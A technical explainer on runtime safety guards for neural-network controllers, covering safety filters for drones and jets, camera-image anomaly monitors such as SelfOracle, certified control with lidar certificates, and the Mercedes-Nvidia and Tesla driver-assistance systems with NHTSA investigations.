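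Rowanhill and colleagues reviewed the autonomous control criteria in two sections of the handbook and found two that the network would have trouble meeting. Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate whether the software contributes to hazards, and criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify all the system's functions.

For these two, they propose verifying the filter instead of every response of the network. If every command passes through the filter, and the filter releases only commands that keep the aircraft within its safety limits, then the network can't break those limits. Engineers would still have to show that:

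- the limits are the right ones, and someone with authority has approved them;
- the model of the aircraft agrees with more detailed simulations;
- the filter allows for wind, other disturbances and delays;
- the filter can satisfy all its limits at the same time.

Two limits that are each reasonable can conflict. For example, a wingman near the geofence might have to turn left to avoid the leader and right to stay inside the fence. Engineers have to prove that the safety filter never lets the aircraft reach such a state.

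The argument only partly satisfies criterion 14.3.3, because it covers only the hazards that the filter prevents. A collision filter, for example, is no evidence that the network won't damage the engine by moving the throttle too abruptly. The network remains a safety-critical component in this design, so the filter doesn't exempt it from all the other criteria. An airworthiness authority would still have to accept the argument for a real aircraft.

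### Winning races

Learned controllers have won their clearest victories over human pilots in small-drone racing. *Champion-level Drone Racing using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its control network received estimates of the drone's position, speed and orientation, the location of the next gate, and its own previous command. It output a total thrust and three rates of rotation, which a conventional controller converted into motor commands. The networks in MonoRace, which won in Abu Dhabi in 2025, and SkyDreamer command the motors directly.

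These victories are evidence of skill, but not of safety near people. Racing rewards speed, and a crash means losing only the race and perhaps the drone. Of Swift's ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent and four a collision with a gate. A racing drone mainly has to recognise gates, and nothing in racing would teach its network to recognise a child or slow down for one.

MonoRace's most reliable network failed in five of 43 flights. If each flight lasted a minute, that would be about seven failures per flight hour. To meet Europe's limit of one death on the ground per million flight hours, no more than one in seven million of those failures could kill someone. A delivery drone would fly more gently and probably fail less often, but race results don't show how much less often.

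Even a light drone can do serious harm at racing speed. At 100 kilometres per hour, it hits as hard as it would after falling 39 metres without air resistance.

Hirshberg and colleagues added a barrier filter to a learned racing drone in simulation. The camera network only roughly estimates where the next gate is, so they enlarged the gate in the filter's map to cover everywhere it might be. The filter then changed the drone's velocity only as much as needed to keep it clear of the enlarged gate. The filtered drone flew more safely than the original, especially on harder courses.

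The filter needs at least one gate in view, and it protects the drone only from gates. It also needs a velocity command to adjust. A network that commands the motors directly doesn't provide one, so its guard would need a detailed model of how motor speeds change the drone's motion.

### Nowhere to stop

A car can usually brake to a halt and stay there for a while. A fast jet has no comparable option. The backup manoeuvre for Guardrails is a level turn through 180 degrees, with a radius of

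R = V²/(g tan φ),

where V is the speed, g is gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. A jet flying straight at a geofence has to start turning at least that far away, and the turn takes about 37 seconds. Afterwards, the jet is still flying and still burning fuel.

A multirotor drone can stop in the air, but it has to keep its motors running to stay there. Its recovery options depend on what has failed and what is below it.

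| Option | What it needs | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | Working motors and clear air above | Collision with other aircraft |
| Hover | Working motors, a position estimate and battery power | Battery runs out, or the drone drifts |
| Land | Control of the drone and clear ground | People or traffic at the landing place |
| Cut power | A switch that works | The drone falls on whatever is below |
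| Open a parachute | Enough height for it to open | The drone drifts with the wind |

Climbing is the natural response to rising ground, as with Auto GCAS, but it takes a drone further into the airspace that crewed aircraft use. Hovering gives an operator time to think. Landing ends the flight, so it is usually the better choice when a drone's position estimate is no longer reliable.

Cutting the power or releasing a parachute through a separate mechanism can work even when the drone no longer responds to flight commands. A power cut also limits how far the drone can go. A drone flying at 15 metres per second, 50 metres up, falls for about 3.2 seconds and travels up to 48 metres. To keep the drone inside a geofence, the guard has to cut the power at least that far from the boundary. A parachute softens the impact but makes the landing place less certain. If the drone descends at 5 metres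 per second from 100 metres, an 8-metre-per-second wind carries it 160 metres.

*Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, describes a guard that NASA's Langley Research Center built for an eight-rotor drone with an ordinary autopilot. The guard chooses among four of the gentler responses: landing at once, returning to a prepared site, holding position and continuing. It recommends landing if the drone is likely to lose its navigation, returning if the drone loses its radio link, and holding position if the drone gets too close to an obstacle. When several problems occur together, landing has the highest priority.

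Safeguard is a separate unit, running on its own hardware, that predicts five times a second where the drone would fall if it lost all power. It warns if that path would cross the edge of the permitted area. This works well for geofencing because the warning comes early enough that cutting the power would still keep the drone inside.

For loss of control, the guard combines the chance that it will happen with the chance that a crash would seriously injure or kill someone. Some of its thresholds look very permissive. The guard recommends continuing when the first chance is just under 50 per cent and the second just under 25 per cent, which together give nearly a one-in-eight chance of serious injury or death. These thresholds may suit a controlled test area, but a drone flying over a town would need much stricter ones.

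### Guarded drones in tests

Singletary and colleagues describe outdoor tests in which Guardrails supervised a four-rotor drone flown by a human. In one test, the drone approached a virtual wall at over 100 kilometres per hour and stopped without crossing it. If the drone could brake at 9.8 m/s², roughly what such a drone can manage by tilting 45 degrees while holding its height, it would need about 39 metres to stop from 100 kilometres per hour.

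The backup controller slowed the drone to a hover and, if it was close to the wall, moved it away. This works for a fence in open air. Near a crowd, the guard would also have to detect people and predict where they might move, because engineers can't program in people's positions in advance as they can a fence's.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested a different guarded drone for much longer in simulation, using *SOTER*, a programming framework that applies the Simplex design to several parts of a drone's software. It pairs each untrusted component with a trusted one. The simulated drone flew between random points for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 kilometres. The trusted components took control 109 times to prevent a possible failure, but the faster, untrusted components were in control more than 96 per cent of the time.

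The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In these cases the guard had triggered the switch to the trusted component, but the computer didn't run it soon enough. Desai and colleagues thought a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, could prevent such crashes.

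## Lane-keeping networks and monitors that check what the network sees

TaxiNet's guard could use GPS position as an independent check, but a car in traffic rarely has an equally good check on its surroundings. Many researchers have therefore built monitors that raise an alarm when the camera image looks unlike the network's training data.

### PilotNet

Researchers often use Nvidia's lane-keeping network PilotNet to test this kind of work. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, describe it under its earlier name, DAVE-2. To collect training data, they mounted three cameras behind a car's windscreen and recorded the images along with the human driver's steering. Once trained, the network used only the centre camera.

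The two side cameras were used to train the network to recover from mistakes. Their images resembled what the centre camera would record if the car had drifted to one side. Software warped the images to produce other shifts and rotations, much as Pomerleau had done for ALVINN, and paired each image with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. The warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, so it distorted cars, poles and trees.

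The network outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. When the car drives straight, r is infinite, which a network can't output, but 1/r is zero. A right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02, and the same bend to the left gives −0.02.

PilotNet has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters, roughly seven times as many as ALVINN had. Nvidia had collected about 72 hours of driving data by March 2016, in sun, fog, rain and snow. The team trained the network only on stretches where the driver stayed in one lane, and included extra examples of bends so that it wouldn't learn to favour driving straight.

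They first tested it in a simulator that replayed about three hours of recorded driving and shifted each image to match where the network would have steered. Whenever the simulated car was more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. Bojarski and colleagues assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, so the score was

autonomy = (1 − 6 × interventions / seconds of driving) × 100%.

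Ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90 per cent. The road tests measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. This was about 98 per cent on a typical drive in New Jersey. The car also drove 10 miles on a busy highway without an intervention.

This was impressive for 2016, but the missing 2 per cent amounts to 12 interventions an hour, counted at six seconds each. The score also hardly changes once interventions become rare. A car that needs one an hour scores 99.83 per cent, and a car that needs one every 1,000 hours scores 99.9998 per cent. By the rule of three, the 10 clean miles show only that the car's underlying rate was below about one intervention every 3.3 miles.

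The score treats all interventions alike, so a slow drift towards the verge counts the same as a swerve into oncoming traffic. The simulated routes came from ordinary human driving, which contains few emergencies, and the network controlled only the steering. The test therefore could not show how often the network would make a fatal mistake.

Bojarski and colleagues also gave the network a picture of a forest with no road. Its first layers produced mostly noise, which the researchers took to mean that it had detected nothing useful. But a network like this outputs a steering command for every image, even when it detects nothing useful.

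### How SelfOracle raises an alarm

Out-of-distribution detection means trying to recognise inputs that differ from the training data. Many of the monitors covered by the review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. An autoencoder trained only on images of sunny roads rebuilds those well but usually rebuilds images of snowstorms less accurately.

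*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes SelfOracle, the best-known example for cars. Its designers recorded 124,638 images of normal driving on three simulator tracks and trained several kinds of autoencoder on them. For each image, they measured the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.

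Next they fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to these errors. This lets an engineer choose a false-alarm rate and calculate the threshold from it. In their example, the distribution has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. Only 5 per cent of normal images should have an error above 0.056, and only 1 per cent above 0.065.

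While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the error over the last few images so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm. If the average exceeds the threshold, it raises an alarm. A human driver or a recovery function would then have to take over, but Stocco and Calzana left that for later work.

The monitor was tested on PilotNet and two other driving networks, in 72 simulations with normal weather, rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. An alarm counted as a success only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The best-known results come from a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its codes.

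| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Intended false-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Crashes and road departures predicted | 405 of 526 (77%) | 294 of 526 (56%) |
| False alarms in normal conditions | 4.6% of windows | 0.2% of windows |
| False alarms in altered light or weather | 11.9% of windows | 5.2% of windows |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 28% | 32% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77 per cent detection rate with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, but its detailed results don't support that combination. With three-second windows, the looser threshold would produce about 55 false alarms an hour in normal conditions.

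SelfOracle could still predict many failures six seconds ahead. At the simulator's top speed of 30 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 3.4 seconds to stop, so six seconds would be plenty of time. But Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result. The bad weather in their simulations built up gradually, so the images were already strange long before each crash. The monitor may have been detecting the weather rather than the coming mistake.

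### Newer tests

According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the main criticism of SelfOracle is that it has no information about what happens inside the driving network. SelfOracle and the network share only their training images. An obvious improvement would be to monitor the network's internal activity.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) tested whether using a network's internal activity helps a monitor detect failures. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. For an end-to-end planner called VAD, a monitor trained on internal activity scored 0.868, while one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path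 scored 0.924. Internal activity may still help in other cases, but a monitor can do well without it.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) retrained SelfOracle on about 126,000 images and tested it on Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia model that outputs a written explanation with each planned path. They compared SelfOracle with a two-second following rule and with a new monitor that checks whether the path matches the explanation. The new monitor gives a language model the path's position relative to the lanes on a detailed map. The best version used Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model.

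| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged, of 9 | False alarms, of 91 safe plans | Extra unsafe plans flagged, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Two-second following rule | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Explanation check with lane map | 7 | 18 | 7 |

SelfOracle did badly, but it doesn't receive the planned path, so it can't detect a bad plan in an ordinary scene. The new monitor did better but still raised a false alarm on a fifth of the safe plans. It also had help that wouldn't be available on the road, because people had first removed the 50 cases out of 150 in which the explanation was unreliable, usually for describing something that wasn't there.

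Reconstruction error has done better on a very small physical vehicle. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, drove a DonkeyCar, a model car with a camera, around an indoor track about 20 metres long. In some runs they darkened or blurred its images, disturbed its steering and throttle, or delayed its processing. Reconstruction error separated these runs from normal ones with an average AUROC of 0.83. The confidence of a separate network, which predicted whether the car would stay on the track, scored only 0.54, barely better than chance.

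The camera monitor also detected the steering faults. Mao and colleagues explain that a car with faulty steering soon leaves its usual path, so the camera's view becomes unfamiliar. The detection is useful for diagnosis, but by then the car may already be leaving the road. They didn't test whether an alarm could stop the car in time.

Researchers have used recordings of real drives in full-size cars to test whether software can predict when the driver will take over from the driver-assistance system. In *BATON* (2026), the best model predicted 28 per cent of takeovers, typically about three seconds ahead, when allowed one false alarm an hour. Drivers take over for many reasons besides danger, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model detects dangerous errors. Even so, *BATON* describes the results as far below what a product would need.

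### 3.6 false stops an hour

One false alarm an hour may sound strict for a research test, but it would be intolerable if each alarm stopped the car. Suppose a monitor checks the camera image once a second and raises a false alarm in only 0.1 per cent of checks. An hour contains 3,600 checks, so the monitor stops a safe car

3,600 × 0.001 = 3.6 times an hour.

A passenger on a half-hour trip would sit through nearly two needless stops.

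Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these mistakes. In 1,000 hours, the monitor raises an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 3,600 false ones, so only about one alarm in 4,000 is real. When dangerous errors are rare, nearly all alarms are false even if the monitor is accurate, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. Reducing false alarms to one in 100 hours would require the monitor to raise no more than one false alarm in 360,000 checks.

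SelfOracle's results look worse in this light. At the stricter threshold, it raises false alarms in 0.2 per cent of three-second windows, or about 2.4 an hour, and still misses 44 per cent of the failures. About 30 per cent of its alarms are correct, but we should expect a far lower share on a real road, where cars crash much less often than they did in the simulation.

An engineer can reduce false alarms by having the monitor wait for several alarms in a row before it acts. If checks were independent, three consecutive false alarms would happen once in a billion tries. But successive checks aren't independent, and neither were TaxiNet's successive images. In *LSRE* (2025), filtering over time cut false alarms from 8.29 to 0.98 per cent of frames during half an hour of normal simulated driving. The remaining false alarms lasted about 18 seconds in total. Waiting also reduces the warning time,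 since a car at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres while the monitor waits for two more checks.

The harm from false alarms also depends on how the car responds to them. *Centaur* (2025) tested several measures of a driving model's uncertainty, the best of which identified 62.8 per cent of its failures. When the car switched to a cautious fallback path after each alarm, its overall driving score fell with every measure, and fell further with those that caught more failures. The fallback was so conservative that it lowered the score more than the mistakes it prevented would have. Reducing missed interventions usually means more false ones, which puts pressure on developers to weaken a guard, as Uber did when it disabled emergency braking on its self-driving test cars to avoid erratic stops.

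### Why unfamiliar doesn't mean dangerous

Better image analysis would reduce some of these errors, but even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would sometimes misjudge safety. Fresh snow on the verge may look nothing like the training data while the road itself is clear and dry. *CUSP* (2026) makes this point about off-road vehicles, which may be safe on new terrain but may make familiar terrain unsafe as their wheels churn it up.

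The network can also be wrong about a scene it has seen many times. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that networks often misread some of the images they were trained on. An out-of-distribution detector should accept those images because they are familiar.

A dangerous object may also be too small to affect the reconstruction error much. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a pedestrian fills 2 per cent of the image. If the autoencoder leaves the pedestrian out, with a squared error of 0.25 on those pixels, the average error rises by 0.005. In SelfOracle's example, the stricter threshold is 0.027 above the average for normal driving, so the missing pedestrian alone wouldn't normally trigger an alarm. Light rain might trigger one, because it changes pixels all over the image.

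Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs, not by whether it recognises unusual inputs. In their experiments, the monitor that was best at recognising unusual inputs was not always the best at rejecting wrong outputs. Judging monitors by the wrong outputs they reject is sensible for driving too, although it is often hard to say which steering angles are wrong.

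A network's own uncertainty comes closer to that standard, but it gives no warning when the network is confident but wrong. In *VTGNet* (2020), 80 per cent of the driving model's failures came with high uncertainty. In one of the remaining failures, the model was confident and drove into the car ahead without slowing. A car ahead is a common sight, so a monitor for unfamiliar images would probably have missed this failure too. A monitor that measured the distance to the car could have caught it.

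### Certified control

Measuring that distance reliably is harder than it sounds, and Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, doubt that a conventional guard can do it well enough. They set three requirements for a monitor:

- It must be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for formal verification or exhaustive testing.
- It must be tolerant, which means that it intervenes only when the proposed action would be a safety risk.
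- It must be sensitive, so that it keeps the car safe across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

A monitor can easily meet any one of these requirements. For example, it would be perfectly sensitive if it never let the car move, or perfectly tolerant if it never intervened. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor in a car can't meet all three, because telling a real obstacle from a harmless one takes complex perception software that nobody can verify.

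A monitor might brake when at least 10 per cent of its lidar points are close to the car. It would then miss a nearby motorcycle that produces 8 per cent of the points, and stop for snowflakes that produce 12 per cent. No threshold avoids both errors. Software that recognises snow could help with both, but engineers would then have to verify it.

Existing systems have the same problem. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple, but it may act too late to prevent a crash. Monitors based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be both tolerant and sensitive, but they rely on the car's full perception system. A Simplex guard has the same weakness if it relies on unverified perception software to describe the scene.

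An alternative, certified control, leaves the difficult work to the main controller, which must send a certificate with each proposed action containing sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The monitor only checks the certificate, and if the check fails, it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a completed sudoku.

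For driving straight ahead, the evidence is a set of lidar points. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled from the car to that spot without hitting anything on the way. The controller removes the points that it thinks are snowflakes and sends a selection of the rest. The monitor then checks that:

- every point is at least the car's stopping distance away;
- the points cover the full width and height of the lane;
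- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

Suppose the largest permitted gap is 20 centimetres in each direction, and a box 30 centimetres wide and high lies just inside the stopping distance. Any valid set must include at least one point from a beam that passes through the space the box occupies. If the controller includes the reflection from the box, the point is too close, and if it misclassifies the box as snow and omits the reflection, the gap is too wide. The monitor rejects the certificate in both cases, and it doesn't need to distinguish boxes from snow to do so.

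### Confetti and cables

Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale race car with a lidar scanner. They dropped pieces of paper in front of it to imitate snow. When the controller's snow filter had suitable settings and there was enough room ahead, the monitor accepted the certificate and let the car continue. They then altered the controller so that it also filtered out thin obstacles, and used plastic cables to imitate fallen branches. The monitor found the gaps and blocked the car.

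The monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and the libraries it used. The team proved by hand that a slightly revised version of the monitor's code met its specification, and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument about gaps for up to 100 points. The experiment shows that the design can work, but the team reported no rates of missed or false interventions, and dropped paper is a milder test than a blizzard.

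They also tried certificates for lane markings, using recordings from real cars running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The controller submitted the camera image and the lane lines it had detected. The monitor checked that the lines were parallel and the right distance apart, and that the image contained matching marks. It caught several mistakes, but it also rejected correct lines when the paint was faded or other cars hid it. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which the team considered too slow for a real car.

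Sunlight reflected along a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line. To catch this error, the team added lidar points to the certificate as evidence that a detected line lies on the ground. In a test with the race car, they stuck one of two tape lines to a raised platform, and the monitor rejected that line.

### What the checker still has to trust

A certificate contains sensor readings, so it is reliable only if the lidar measures distances correctly and signs its readings so that a faulty controller can't alter or invent them. Jackson and colleagues didn't build signing into the lidar test, but they timed one signing method at 1.4 milliseconds for 100 points. The monitor also depends on the brakes, the low-level software that operates them and, like any guard, the assumed stopping distance.

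The lidar monitor also needs the lane's position, which requires a separate certificate. That certificate relies on the controller's estimate of where the ground is, which the team found no simple way to check. Steep or uneven roads could make the estimate wrong.

Even with perfect sensors, the certificate proves only that no sufficiently large object is within the stopping distance at that moment. A thin pole could fit between the points. A paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same gap, so the monitor would stop the car for both. The certificate also doesn't cover a car about to cross from a side road, although Jackson and colleagues suggest adding rules like those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

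The monitor could also intervene falsely, for example by stopping a safe car on an empty road because a bug kept the controller from producing a valid certificate. The same base-rate arithmetic applies here, so the controller would have to produce valid certificates almost without fail.

End-to-end networks fit certified control poorly, because it assumes that the controller can justify its actions with evidence. PilotNet outputs only a turning radius. Alpamayo's written explanations look more like a justification, but they are the model's own account of the scene, and Yu and colleagues found that a third of them were unreliable. In principle, a separate program could select the lidar points for an end-to-end network. That program could be as complicated as its designers liked, because certified control doesn't require trust in whatever assembles the certificate.

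## Driver assistance on sale: Mercedes-Benz with Nvidia, and Tesla

An end-to-end network usually can't provide evidence that its plan is safe, so a carmaker that sells one needs another way to catch its mistakes. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, Nvidia pairs the network with a conventional driving system. Tesla uses a single learned policy and has said much less about checks outside it. Mercedes-Benz and Tesla both sell Level 2 driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary.

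### Two driving systems in one car

Nvidia's software for the CLA, DRIVE AV, contains two stacks, or sets of driving programs. According to Nvidia, an end-to-end stack does the main driving, and a classical safety stack runs in parallel to provide redundancy and guardrails.

Nvidia's (2025) product brief for Halos, its safety system for self-driving cars, includes a more detailed diagram. The diagram shows two inputs, sensor data and navigation. The end-to-end model proposes a plan, and a modular stack with separate perception, prediction and planning can supply a fallback. The diagram also has boxes for "safety guardrails" and for "anomalies and uncertainty". The controller receives either a validated end-to-end plan or the fallback plan.

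This resembles a Simplex guard, with the modular stack as the recovery function. But a Simplex recovery function should be simple enough to verify, and this one has to perceive and predict traffic. Nvidia's general safety report describes conventional driving software that runs more than 20 neural networks at once, so the fallback may depend on learned components too.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the car chooses between the plans using a "policy and safety evaluator" that switches to the simpler stack if the system isn't very confident, TechInformed reported. Nvidia's public documents don't explain how the evaluator measures confidence, what its threshold is or how often it intervenes.

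Those details matter because an evaluator that relied on the network's confidence would approve a bad plan if the network was confident in it, whereas one that compared the plan with separately detected obstacles might reject it. Nvidia probably combines the two methods to some extent. It describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions that include automatic emergency braking and their own perception of the surroundings. It also contributes to IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions behind rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but its documents don't specify which assumptions the CLA uses.

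The timing of a rejection matters as much as the rule behind it. Suppose the CLA is about to turn left across a lane and needs four seconds to clear it. An oncoming car 50 metres away, travelling at 14 metres per second, will arrive in about 3.6 seconds. The CLA can wait if the guardrails reject the turn before it enters the lane, but if they reject it two seconds later, braking would leave the CLA standing in the other car's path. A guard for city driving therefore has to check whole manoeuvres before they begin, which is harder than checking a stopping distance.

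### What the two stacks share

The CLA's system uses ten cameras, five radar sensors and twelve ultrasonic sensors (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). Ultrasonic sensors work only at short range, so at speed both stacks have to rely on the cameras and radar. Radar still works in glare that blinds a camera, so it could protect against that common-cause failure. Whether it does depends on how much weight the safety stack gives to a radar reading that the cameras don't confirm, which Nvidia hasn't disclosed.

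The stacks probably share a computer as well. Ashby gives its capacity as 254 trillion operations per second, the figure Nvidia quotes for a single DRIVE Orin chip. Independent assessors found that this chip meets ASIL D for design faults and the lower ASIL B for handling random faults. Their assessment is useful evidence about the chip, but it doesn't show that either stack drives well.

Mercedes and Nvidia plan stronger separation for a Level 4 version of the S-Class. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes backup computing in case a processor fails, and lidar in addition to cameras and radar. The CLA can do with less because the driver is its final fallback. Nvidia's safety report says that a Level 2 system should respond to a failure by returning control to the driver, while a Level 3 or 4 system has to keep operating until it reaches a safe state.

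Tests of Nvidia's published Alpamayo models don't measure the CLA's performance either. Soares explains that Nvidia refines and compresses its research models before putting them in production cars. The model in which Yu and colleagues found unreliable explanations may therefore behave quite differently from the one in customers' cars.

### What the five stars measured

The CLA earned five stars from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, which also named it Best Performer of 2025. The rating combines scores for adult protection, child protection, pedestrian and cyclist protection, and safety assistance. Nvidia credits the car's active safety features with part of the result.

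In the emergency-braking tests, a car approaches a dummy or soft target on a test track in a scripted scenario. The rating is therefore reasonable evidence that emergency braking, one of Nvidia's guardrails, works in common kinds of collision. But the end-to-end model doesn't drive through a city in these tests, so they can't measure how often it makes a dangerous plan or how often the evaluator rejects one. Euro NCAP grades motorway driver assistance in a separate programme.

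Nvidia's engineers treat these as different kinds of evidence. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, lists illustrative targets. One is to pass every variation of the emergency-braking test in one Euro NCAP scenario. Another is to have at most one instance of needless emergency braking at high speed in 10,000 hours, a rate 36,000 times lower than the 3.6 false stops an hour in the camera-monitor example.

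For city driving, Topan and colleagues use the example of junctions where the car has to find its own gap in traffic. At most once in 20,000 hours, the system may cause a conflict that drivers can't generally be expected to control. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 60,000 hours without such a conflict. Topan and colleagues would extract the junctions from those hours and replay them in simulation. To find out how far the simulator can be trusted, they would also rerun recorded drives with the same software and see where the results differ from what happened on the road.

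A fleet of 100,000 cars, each using the system for 200 hours a year, would drive 20 million hours. At the target rate, it would have 1,000 of these conflicts a year, though many would not end in a crash. The target excludes conflicts that drivers can control, so it already depends on the human guard working.

### Where customers can use it

In early December 2026, most CLA owners in Germany and the United States still can't use MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, Mercedes's city-driving system.

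| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-free motorway driving | End of 2026, up to 130 km/h | Early access in California from December 2026, nationwide during 2027 |
| Assisted driving along the whole route, including cities | Early access in Stuttgart and Munich from December 2026, general release in the first half of 2027 | Early access in California from December 2026, general release in the first half of 2027 |

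Ashby reports these dates from Mercedes. In January 2026, Nvidia expected a US launch within three months. The city system has been available in China since the new CLA went on sale there, but EVMagz reports that Mercedes developed that version with the Chinese company Momenta, so the record of cars in China is not evidence about Nvidia's two stacks.

Mercedes staff have often called the system "Level 2++", a term no standard defines, as La Rocco notes in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*. La Rocco took a test ride through central Berlin in October and found the car cautious overall. It handled manoeuvring lorries, cargo bikes and temporary lane markings without help. But on one right turn it moved too boldly, and a cyclist had to swerve around it.

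A count of driver takeovers would record that ride as a success, even though it was the cyclist who avoided the collision. Safety statistics for a system like this need to include the times when other people avoided a collision.

### Tesla's single network

Tesla calls its system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Version 12, widely released to customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with one neural network. Later versions extended the network to motorways. A cabin camera checks whether the driver is watching the road.

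In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI software, explained why the company prefers a single network. In one of his examples, a driver can go through a large puddle or steer around it into the oncoming lane, which is usually dangerous but may be fine if the lane is clearly empty. Rules that weigh these options correctly are hard to write, and there are thousands of similar cases. A network can learn the trade-off from how people drive.

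Tesla's fleet strengthens this argument because no test fleet could collect rare examples as quickly. Elluswamy said that Tesla's cars could supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours. At that rate, a situation that arises once in 100 million hours would occur somewhere in the fleet about every 23 days.

A guard with many traffic rules could interfere with this kind of judgement. If it prohibited crossing the centre line, the car would have to drive through the puddle or stop. This is an argument only against broad rules, since a guard that just brakes for a solid object in the car's path wouldn't affect how the network handles puddles. A large dataset helps to train the network, but it doesn't show how often the trained network will fail.

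Tesla has described some safeguards. Its cars have automatic emergency braking, and its 2019 driving computer had two chips so that one could continue if the other failed. Elluswamy said that the network can also produce intermediate outputs, such as a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, which help engineers find faults. Tesla has not said publicly whether a separate program can reject the network's plan. There may well be one, but outsiders can't count it in the system's favor without examining it.

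Tesla's choice of sensors makes common-cause failures a bigger concern. It stopped fitting forward radar to its main models in 2021 and has relied on cameras since. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that radar and lidar reduce safety when they disagree with the cameras, because the software then has to choose between conflicting readings. But he had earlier acknowledged in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

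### What US investigators are examining

NHTSA opened a federal investigation into this weakness in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. It has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is the last stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. 快科技, citing the news site Electrek, reports that the investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In each crash, sun glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view.

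In July 2026 NHTSA demanded material related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "radar saves us". It also asked about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the warning drivers get when FSD's performance degrades from red to yellow and removed its sound. If the driver is the guard, that warning is part of the monitor, and making it less noticeable could delay the takeover.

NHTSA opened a second investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. It covered 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua report that 新浪汽车 republished as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. NHTSA also said it would look at how FSD behaves at railway crossings. Problems at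 crossings may persist in recent software, since a driver reported in August 2026 that version 14.3.7 failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly drove into a train, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*.

Tesla has also recalled cars over these systems and fixed them with software updates. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars with a test version of FSD that could cross junctions illegally. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars to strengthen the attention checks in Autopilot, its older and simpler system. Both recalls came before version 12 was widely released, so they are weak evidence about the end-to-end network. The first four low-visibility crashes happened between November 2023 and May 2024, during the changeover to version 12.

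Crash reports are harder to interpret because Tesla redacts much of what it files. It reported a record 236 crashes involving driver assistance for July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). In October Tesla's filings confirmed that driver assistance was engaged when a car crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds three more cases. The articles use the phrase "Autopilot or FSD" because the public records don't show which system was on, let alone which version.

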